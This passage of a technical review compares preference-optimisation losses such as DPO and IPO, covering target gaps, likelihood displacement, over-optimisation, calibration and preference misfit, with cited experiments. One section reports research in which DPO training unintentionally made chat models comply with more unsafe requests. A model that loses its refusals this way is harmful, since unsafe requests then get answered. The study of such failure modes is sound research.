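With one label per pair, IPO gives every pair the same target, 1/(2β). *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this uniform target strengthens the training signal on nearly tied pairs and weakens it on pairs with a clear winner. The criticism is fair for a pair considered alone, but where opposing labels average out, the effective target moves towards (2p − 1)/(2β).

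### The three-response experiment

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on problems small enough to check by hand. In one problem, the policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, one for each of the responses a, b and c. The dataset contained three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps with nine comparisons per step, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

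DPO learned to choose *a* every time at every value of β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as β increased.

At β = 1, IPO sets a target gap of 1/2 for every pair, but the three targets can't all be met, because the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two gaps. If each of the smaller gaps is d, the total loss is 2(d − 1/2)² + (2d − 1/2)², which is lowest at d = 1/3. So a leads b by 1/3, b leads c by 1/3, and a leads c by 2/3. Average win probabilities give the same gaps. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, a scores 5/6, b scores 1/2 and c scores 1/6. The final policy produces a 45% of the time, b 32% and c 23%.

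DPO has no such balance, because no label contradicts the order and widening every gap therefore always lowers the loss. The experiment confirms the mathematics but is far from normal practice. Over 18,000 steps the program used each comparison about 54,000 times, while developers typically train a language model on each pair once or a few times. The program also trained only three free numbers, so one pair could not influence another in the way that pairs do inside a network.

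Azar and colleagues describe a second danger, that DPO drives the probability of any response that never wins to zero. They consider this more common in real data, since a response that appears only once has at least an even chance of having lost. The dataset they print for this experiment cannot show the effect, because it contains only a beating b and b beating a, so neither loss function changes the score of response c. If one comparison in which a beats c is added, DPO pushes c's probability towards zero, while IPO at β = 1 leaves it at 23%.

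### Same order, different spacing

Although the two losses are very different, they favour the same responses under idealised conditions, where the policy can be any distribution, the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, and there are enough labels to reveal every p.

For IPO, the best policy π\* satisfies log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) = g(y)/β plus a constant, where g(y) is the average win probability of response y. The higher a response's average win probability, the more it gains relative to the reference policy.

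For DPO, let s(y) be log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h is the difference between two values of s. Setting the slope of the average loss to zero for each response y gives

average over y′ of σ(β(s(y) − s(y′))) = average over y′ of p(y ≻ y′)

The right side is g(y). The left side is the average win probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict, and it rises whenever s(y) rises. A response with a higher g(y) must therefore have a higher s(y). This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, as long as a finite optimum exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the corresponding theorem that reward models rank responses by Borda count, which is the total of a response's win probabilities against all the others.

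DPO and IPO both raise the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy, but by different amounts, and this difference can change which response the model gives more often. Suppose the reference policy favours B over A by 3 to 1, and 80% of raters prefer A. At β = 1, DPO multiplies A's odds by 4, which is enough for A to overtake B, and the model gives A 57% of the time. IPO multiplies A's odds by only 1.35, so B remains more likely and the model gives A 31% of the time.

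Azar and colleagues report an experiment with four responses in which DPO and IPO chose different winners at β = 0.1, but the preference probabilities they print don't support this result. Response 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time, and its average win probability is 0.69. Response 1, which they say DPO chose, beats response 2 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time, and its average is 0.50. With a uniform reference policy, both methods should rank response 4 first unless response 2 makes up more than half of the sampled responses. Averaging the log-odds also puts response 4 ahead. Either the printed probabilities or the reported result must be wrong.

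A response's average win probability depends on which responses it is compared with, and here IPO and DPO do differ. In the earlier example, 80% of raters prefer A to B. Suppose there is also a response D, which practically everyone considers worse than both. If μ never supplies D, IPO's gap between A and B at β = 1 is 0.3. If μ supplies D 90% of the time, A and B both win nearly all their comparisons, and the gap falls to 0.03. DPO's gap is 1.39 in both cases, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds. An IPO gap therefore depends on both the strength of the preference and the mix of responses in the dataset.

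Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the choice of μ can also change the order. They constructed preferences with a consistent ranking from best to worst for which the choice of μ can make IPO put the best response in any position except last. If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, IPO keeps the correct order under every μ. In most real datasets each prompt has only one pair, so these results describe what a network might learn from many similar prompts more than what it learns from any single prompt.

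### Results on language models

The original IPO experiments involved no language models. Xu and colleagues later tracked the gap between preferred and rejected responses in seven models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained at β = 0.1. With DPO the final gap ranged from 204 to 1,540. With IPO it ranged from 0.5 to 7.2, around the predicted value of 5. When they varied β in IPO from 0.01 to 0.2, the gap broadly followed 1/(2β), with an average error of 33%:

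| β | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| 0.02 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

The DPO gaps are far larger than logarithmic growth on an isolated pair could produce. At β = 0.1 and a gap of 1,540, a pair's weight in the gradient is about 10⁻⁶⁷, so the pair can no longer widen its own gap. The growth presumably comes from other pairs that share the same parameters. Xu and colleagues' theory explains why DPO's gap keeps growing and identity preference optimisation's stops, but it doesn't predict the size of DPO's gaps because it accounts for the other pairs with a fitted constant.

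IPO does limit the gap, then. It is less clear that this produces a better model. Xu and colleagues also trained three models on UltraFeedback and scored them on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response follows explicit instructions:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 63.1% | 65.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
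| Ministral-3-8B | 70.3% | 71.9% | 70.3% |

IPO scored below DPO on all three and did no better than supervised fine-tuning on two. These runs used default settings, with β = 0.1 for both methods, which keeps IPO much closer than DPO to the reference policy. The result is a good reason not to copy DPO's β into IPO, but it is weak evidence of how IPO performs when properly tuned.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did the tuning. They compared eight methods, trying at least six values of β for each and usually several learning rates, and spent about 651 GPU-days in total. At their best settings DPO and IPO were nearly level:

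| Test and model | DPO | IPO | Best β for DPO | Best β for IPO | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |
| ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 19.1% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |

The figures for the summaries and for ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, are win rates. Those for mathematics are average success rates. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-adjusted win rate of all eight methods on AlpacaEval 2. An earlier paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also described the two losses as having a similar trade-off between performance and KL divergence.

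The last column of the table is the most revealing. A target gap of 500 is hardly a restraint, and a single pass through the data at the low learning rates in these experiments may well end far short of it. Xu and colleagues' equations for an isolated pair show what would follow. With training time in arbitrary units, and the IPO loss multiplied by β² to put it on the same scale as DPO's, they give these values of h:

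| β | DPO after 1,000 units | IPO after 1,000 units | DPO after 10,000 units | IPO after 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 5.0 | 45.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 44.3 | 43.2 |

At β = 1 and β = 0.1, IPO has already reached its target while DPO's gap is still growing. At β = 0.01, neither method's gap is close to levelling off after 1,000 units, and the two gaps are almost equal after 10,000. This suggests that when developers tune both methods for benchmark scores, they tend to choose settings where the length of training limits the gap and the shape of the loss matters little. IPO's finite target should matter more in long runs, with repeated passes over a small dataset, or when staying near the reference policy is a goal in itself.

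Even then, the target applies only to responses in the dataset. Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and a dataset that compares only two of them. The KL-penalised objective has a single best policy, but every policy that gives those two responses in the right ratio minimises the IPO loss. One such policy gives the third response, which no rater has seen, 99% of the time.

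## How far does the trained model still drift, and which added penalties limit it?

IPO keeps the gap h finite, but neither IPO nor DPO determines the two individual probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22, and training moves them to −25 and −60. The preferred response's log-probability has changed by −5 and the rejected one's by −38, so h = −5 − (−38) = 33. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.04, but the preferred response is now 148 times less likely than it was under the reference policy.

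IPO's target at β = 0.1 is a gap of 5, so it penalises a gap of 33. But log-probabilities of −25 and −32 give a gap of 5 and an IPO loss of zero, even though the preferred response's probability has fallen just as far as in the case with a gap of 33. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the gap, h, unchanged. Both losses therefore control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how close either probability stays to its value under the reference policy.

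### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses gain whatever these lose. The amount lost by one pair is trivial, since the two responses in the example together held about two billionths of the total. But training rarely changes the probability of one response in isolation, and many similar responses can become less likely together. The shift is harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of the preferred response, but it can also move to responses with the opposite meaning or to text that no rater has seen.

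Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though training has lowered the loss. To find the cause, they stripped the problem down to one prompt and two one-word answers, and trained three small models with DPO. The table gives averages over ten prompts, with the lowest probability the preferred word reached during training:

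| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word before | Lowest during training | Contrary words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The bad cases are those where the two answers in a pair mean nearly the same thing.

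DPO can make a preferred word less likely because of how a model scores words. The model computes an internal vector from the text so far and compares it with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. A DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected words' vectors. In a simplified example, a single number records how negative each word is: 1.5 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector by a multiple of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If that multiple is 1, each word's score changes by its own number times −0.5, so "Never" loses 0.75, "No" loses 0.5 and "Yes" gains 0.5. The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues proved that the same kind of overlap between vectors governs how fast the preferred word's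 probability falls.

For longer responses, they derived a similarity score that adds up the model's internal vectors across each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in those with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not usefully predict these changes. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results, here and with the one-word answers.

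Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so a reward model had to break the tie. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that many of these labels reflected almost no preference. Yet DPO initially gives such a pair the same weight as one that pairs a refusal with a dangerous answer. This is a concrete harm from treating weak preferences like strong ones, although similarity inside the model need not match how close raters consider the two replies.

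Discarding the similar pairs fixed the problem. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Scoring the data takes only one pass of the model over it, but the method discards at least 85% of the comparisons, which a developer with a small or expensive dataset may not accept.

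### When drift starts to hurt

Some fall in the preferred responses' probability is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own output. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the reference policy's own responses is minus KL(π_ref ‖ π). This average is zero at the start of training and negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. In their experiments, the models first improved as the average fell, then got worse as it fell further.

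This rise and fall is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured it in RLHF using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against the second model, and tracked the gold score. DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

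Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a different loss), testing each method at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, as KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. At the lowest values of β, which limit drift least, models did best after about a quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

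IPO moved less than the other two at the same β and over-optimised less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and did worst. Win rates fitted the curve Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF,

d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. A plain quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact formula shouldn't be taken too seriously.

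The usual training statistics don't show where the peak is. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly by raw probability, but even correct ranking doesn't guarantee good output. In the example at the start of this section, the preferred response has the higher probability both before and after training, so ranking accuracy doesn't reflect the 148-fold fall in that response's probability.

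The problem is again that the data don't determine the probabilities of unseen responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed this in a small network that chose one of three actions at each step, with a sequence of actions representing a response. They first trained it to imitate the preferred sequence, then trained it on a single comparison. Under all three methods they tested, DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences in the pair became less probable, and sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of the probability.

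In language models, this extrapolation is partly towards length. Implicit rewards tracked response length more closely in the smaller models than in the larger ones. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

### Confidence after training

Those experiments date from 2024 and used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. More recent work studies another kind of drift, a change in how confident a model is in its answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

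Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven question-answering tasks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other allowed labels. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

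| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

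Xie and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that DPO induces overconfidence. Their starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident. DPO reduced its calibration error, which they attribute to better accuracy, but left the error more than three times as high as supervised fine-tuning did. DPO also made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, especially on school-level maths problems, where the separation between right and wrong answers fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

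The formula for DPO's optimum suggests why. For a group of yes/no questions that the model can't distinguish, where "yes" is correct 70% of the time, supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of "yes" by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), which is about 4,800 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, the trained model would give it about 0.9998.

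Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, using correct answers sampled from the model itself for the open questions. The second row of the table shows the effect on a model that had just been trained with reinforcement learning. The effect may not matter to a developer who only wants better-written replies, but it probably should matter to one who uses the model's confidence to decide when to look something up or ask a human.

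### Changing the loss on the gap

The cheapest remedy is to replace the DPO loss with another function of βh. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, which treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family of convex losses:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of a growing gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | The push weakens but never stops |
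| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | The push stops at βh = 1 |
| IPO, multiplied by β² | (βh − ½)² | The push reverses beyond βh = ½ |

Let f stand for any smooth loss in the family. While the gap is small,

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h²

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term rewards a wider gap. The last term penalises the square of the gap and acts as the regulariser. The two terms balance at βh = −f′(0)/f″(0), which is 2 for DPO and ½ for IPO. This is one reason IPO stays much closer to the reference policy than DPO does at the same β.

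Whatever the choice of f, the squared term still covers only the pairs in the dataset. Changing the loss shape requires no extra computation and can limit the gap, but it does not constrain absolute probabilities or unseen responses. The analysis by Razin and colleagues applies to the whole family of losses, and all three losses in the table led to over-optimisation on the Reddit summaries.

A second approach gives each pair its own finite target. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first train an ordinary reward model and then train the policy with the loss

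(βh − [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])²

At β = 0.1, a pair of near-identical refusals with a reward gap of 0.2 has a target of h = 2, and a clear-cut pair with a reward gap of 3 has a target of 30. These targets bring an estimate of preference strength back into the loss, although the estimate is only as good as the reward model. Training can still make both responses less likely.

Reward gaps stay finite because reward models don't fit every label. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* by training on randomly flipped labels. A policy trained through its implicit rewards could memorise all the labels, while a reward model built on the same network, with a single-number output, did no better than guessing.

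They also compared methods on Pythia 2.8B. A separate reward model built on Mistral-7B supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the researchers knew the true preferences and could add noise by flipping labels:

| Method | Win rate, no added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Regression on reward gaps | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 hours |
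| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Regression on reward gaps barely helped when the labels were clean, but it improved results by six points when 30% of the labels were wrong. The test favoured this method because the true preferences and the reward model both followed the Bradley–Terry model.

### Holding up the probabilities

To stop the preferred response from falling, one can reward its probability directly by adding

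−λ log π(y_w|x)

to the DPO loss, where λ sets the weight of the new term. This is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. It gives a simple bound. The DPO part starts at 0.69 and can't go below zero, so if training lowers the combined loss, the preferred responses' log-probability can't have fallen by more than 0.69/λ on average. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 6.9, and with λ = 1 it is 0.69, or about a halving of the probability.

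The term needs no extra model, but it adds a setting to tune. However, it also pulls the policy towards imitating every preferred response in the data, including mediocre ones that were only better than a worse alternative. In the refusal experiments, the term prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose more when Razin and colleagues filtered the data instead.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025) tested RPO, a version of DPO with a likelihood term, on Pythia 1B. Its summaries beat human-written ones 34.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for plain DPO. On film reviews, scored by the probability a classifier gives that the text is positive, RPO reached 93.5% and DPO 95.0%. Preventing displacement evidently doesn't guarantee better output on tasks where displacement did little harm.

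Jiang and colleagues instead apply the likelihood term to the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, and optionally to pretraining text, rewarding the model for giving them high probability. They drop the reference policy altogether. If the fine-tuning examples resemble the reference policy's output, the term approximates a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π). It therefore protects what the model could already do, and covers prompts outside the preference data. The method requires the original training data, which people who fine-tune someone else's open model often don't have.

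Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, also protect the rejected response. Rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so pushing their tokens towards zero may damage grammar or reasoning that the model needs elsewhere. SLIME has three terms:

- a likelihood term on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens;
- a penalty on each token of the rejected response, which grows quickly once the token's probability drops below about 29%;
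- a gap term, which vanishes once the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 1.5.

At the default settings, the second term adds about 0.014 to the loss for a token with a probability of 50%, 2.1 at 1%, and 18 at 0.01%, before averaging over the tokens. It therefore heavily penalises collapses like the one in the opening example, from −22 to −60. SLIME saves memory because it has no reference policy, but none of its terms involve responses outside the data, and it has seven settings to choose.

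Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, a test of conversation rated out of 10, and Arena-Hard, which reports win rates:

| Model | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SLIME | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8% | 13.1% |

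The SLIME paper reports that SLIME consistently outperforms DPO, but on Arena-Hard it lost to DPO with Llama, and its leads with the other two models are within the margin of error. Both added terms seem to help. On Gemma, removing the likelihood term cut the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, and removing the penalty on rejected tokens cut it to 5.74. The evidence that they help by preventing displacement is indirect, because the comparisons use benchmark scores and not the probabilities of the responses. The paper also ran DPO only at a β of 0.1, and careful tuning has erased differences between methods before.

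### Penalising large gains in probability

A likelihood term limits how far a response's probability falls, while the chi-squared penalty limits how far it rises. The ratio w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. KL divergence averages log w over the policy's responses, so a response that has become a million times more likely counts as only 13.8 in that average. The chi-squared divergence averages w itself and subtracts 1, so the same response counts as a million.

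Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, combine the two penalties. Take the objective

average reward − β × (KL divergence + ½ chi-squared divergence)

Setting the objective's slope to zero for each response gives r(x, y) = β(w + log w) plus a constant, whereas the KL penalty alone would give β log w plus a constant. The new method, χPO, therefore replaces log w with w + log w in the DPO loss, and also caps the resulting gap between the two responses. The change takes about one line of code and no extra memory.

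The ideal policy drifts much less when a chi-squared penalty is added to the KL penalty. Suppose one response's probability hasn't changed, and a second response has a reward 1 higher. At β = 0.1, the second response becomes 22,000 times more likely with the KL penalty alone, and 8.8 times more likely with both penalties.

In return, Huang and colleagues can prove a limit on how far the χPO policy's expected reward falls short of any other policy's. The limit shrinks as the dataset grows, and it depends on the average of w under the comparison policy, which measures how well the data cover that policy's responses. A comparable guarantee for DPO needs data that cover every policy the training might produce. The χPO proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can express the ideal policy, and that the pairs came from the reference policy. Public datasets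 of other models' responses don't meet the last condition.

The penalty also does little to stop responses from losing probability. In the opening example, w is 0.0067 for the preferred response and nearly zero for the rejected one, so adding w to log w changes the gap only from 33 to 33.007. Apart from the cap, χPO treats that pair almost exactly as DPO does. A developer worried about refusals turning into compliance would also want a likelihood term or filtered data.

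Xu, Kang and colleagues reimplemented χPO and tested it on Pythia 1B. It scored 39.2% on summaries, about the same as DPO's 38.8%, and 92.8% on film reviews, below DPO's 95.0%. So far the case for χPO depends more on its proof than on measured gains.

Their own method gives reason to doubt that distance from the reference policy is the right thing to penalise. They fine-tune a reward model to give low scores to whatever it would otherwise rate highest, while still fitting the labels, which makes it pessimistic about responses the data don't cover. Reinforcement learning against this model, with no KL penalty, reached a KL divergence of 114 and won 40.8% of comparisons. Against an ordinary reward model, training without a penalty reached a divergence of 193 and won 7.2%. Adding a KL penalty with the ordinary model reduced the divergence to 9.2 and raised the win rate to 40.2%.

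A policy can evidently drift a long way and still be good if the scores used to train it are reliable far from the data. But the pessimistic method is less simple than direct training, and in this test it scored 0.6 points higher than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

### Drawing fresh samples

The other way to deal with unseen responses is to sample and evaluate them during training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes online IPO, in which the current policy generates two new responses to each prompt and a trained preference model estimates the probability p that the first is preferred to the second. Training then applies the IPO loss to both orderings of the pair, weighted by p and 1 − p. If an unusual response gains probability, it will soon appear among the samples, and the preference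 model will evaluate it.

This also changes what the policy is aiming at. Ordinary IPO rewards a response for its average win probability against μ, the fixed distribution that supplied the dataset. In online IPO the opponents come from the policy itself, so the solution satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/β)

where p(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. The policy appears on both sides because it has to be the best reply to itself. Calandriello and colleagues proved that this is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win comparisons while paying for their own KL divergence. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

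In the earlier example, the bad response D made up 90% of the dataset's responses, which cut IPO's gap between A and B to a tenth of its size. In online training, the policy soon stops producing D, so the strength of the preference between A and B again determines most of the gap. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy over the three responses, the gap is about 3, compared with 0.3 for ordinary IPO on that dataset.

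An earlier algorithm, Nash-MD, uses reinforcement learning to seek the same kind of equilibrium, and draws the opponent's responses from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues combined this blend with the IPO loss to form IPO-MD. At its solution, the blended policy is the equilibrium of the original game with β divided by 1 − c, where c is the reference policy's share of the blend. A share of 0.125 therefore has the effect of increasing β by about 14%.

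The tests of these methods used news summaries, a policy with 770 million parameters, a preference model with 3 billion, and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred online IPO to online DPO 60.8% of the time and to Nash-MD 62.1% of the time. Online IPO and IPO-MD performed too similarly to rank. Training was slow, at about 24 hours per 20,000 steps, because it involved generating text. The results cover only one task and a policy that is tiny by current standards.

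Iterative DPO applies the same idea less often. After each round, the policy generates new responses, and a preference model picks the best and worst to train on. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it beat ordinary DPO by 9.4 points when the labels were clean. They attribute part of that lead to the separate preference model, which judged new responses more accurately than the policy's own implicit rewards did.

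With 45% of the labels flipped, though, iterative DPO got worse with every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, while ordinary DPO stayed at 37.6%. Fresh samples let a preference model correct the policy on responses the dataset doesn't cover, but a bad preference model can make the policy worse on those same responses.

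## Can preference probabilities always be written as differences between scores?

DPO and ordinary reward models give each response a score and predict preferences from score differences. This works only if the preferences fit together in a particular way. For any three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Under the Bradley–Terry model each bracket is a log-odds, so the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Conversely, if these sums are zero for every three responses, one can pick any response as a baseline and score the others by their log-odds against it.

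A policy's gaps h satisfy this condition whatever the loss, because each gap is a difference between two numbers, one for each response. DPO's ideal gaps are log-odds divided by β, and there may be no policy that produces them all. IPO avoids this problem by using differences in average win probability instead, which always satisfy the condition.

### A cycle and a consistent ordering

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. Each log-odds is 1.39, so they sum to 4.16, whereas differences between scores would sum to zero. A cycle can also arise when every rater ranks the responses consistently. If a third of raters rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

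If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair. DPO's optimal policy then has the same odds among the three responses as the reference policy, even though one response in each pair is preferred 80% of the time.

Some preferences can't be written as score differences even though they contain no cycle. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% also prefer A to C. Scores that match the first two figures give A over C log-odds of 2.77, which is a probability of 94%. A constant error rate can produce this pattern. If everyone agrees on the order A, B, C but one label in five is wrong for every pair, all three preferences come out at 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors are rarer when the responses are further apart.

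With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C. They rank A, B and C correctly but understate the two adjacent preferences and overstate the preference for A over C. At β = 1, DPO's gap is 0.97 for each adjacent pair and 1.94 between A and C, whereas the log-odds of all three preferences are 1.39.

### Measuring the misfit

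*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the triangle test into a measure called triangle-curl. Triangle-curl is the average square of the sum of the log-odds around the triangle, when a prompt and three independent responses are drawn from the distribution that supplied the dataset. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

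They use it to bound the excess loss, which is how far the average DPO loss must stay above that of a predictor free to give every pair its own probability:

lowest excess loss ≤ (capacity error)/8 + (triangle-curl)/24

To define the capacity error, give each response an ideal score equal to its average log-odds against a random response. The capacity error is the average squared difference between the ideal score gaps and the closest ones the network can produce. For a model that can express any scores it is zero, which leaves only the second term. With three equally likely responses, the two examples above give:

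| Preferences | Triangle-curl | Upper bound on excess loss | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3.84 | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| Consistent ordering, all at 80% | 0.43 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

If every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. At δ = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.006 for the cycle and 0.0007 for the ordering. These bounds are loose, but they don't depend on the size of the network. A larger model can find better scores, but no set of scores can remove the triangle-curl, because it depends only on the preferences.

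Training on a finite dataset adds two more terms to the upper bound. One measures how easily the network can fit random labels and may rise as the network grows. The other is proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons, so quadrupling the data halves it. The proofs apply to simple feed-forward networks with capped scores and exclude unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

Lower loss is only a means to an end, so Wills and colleagues also track how often the policy raises the odds of the response a rater prefers, relative to the reference policy. They show that this rate falls short of the best possible rate by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. In the consistent ordering there is no shortfall, because DPO moves all three pairs in the right direction. The misfit affects only preference strength, which does not affect this rate. In the cycle, no scores can get all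 three directions right.

Wills and colleagues warn that even a perfect rate would not show that the model's responses are better. One response's probability can rise relative to another's while both probabilities fall, as in likelihood displacement.

Nobody yet knows how large triangle-curl is in real preference data. Measuring it requires good estimates of p for all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, and we can't get these from most datasets. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work.

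### What the fit recovers instead

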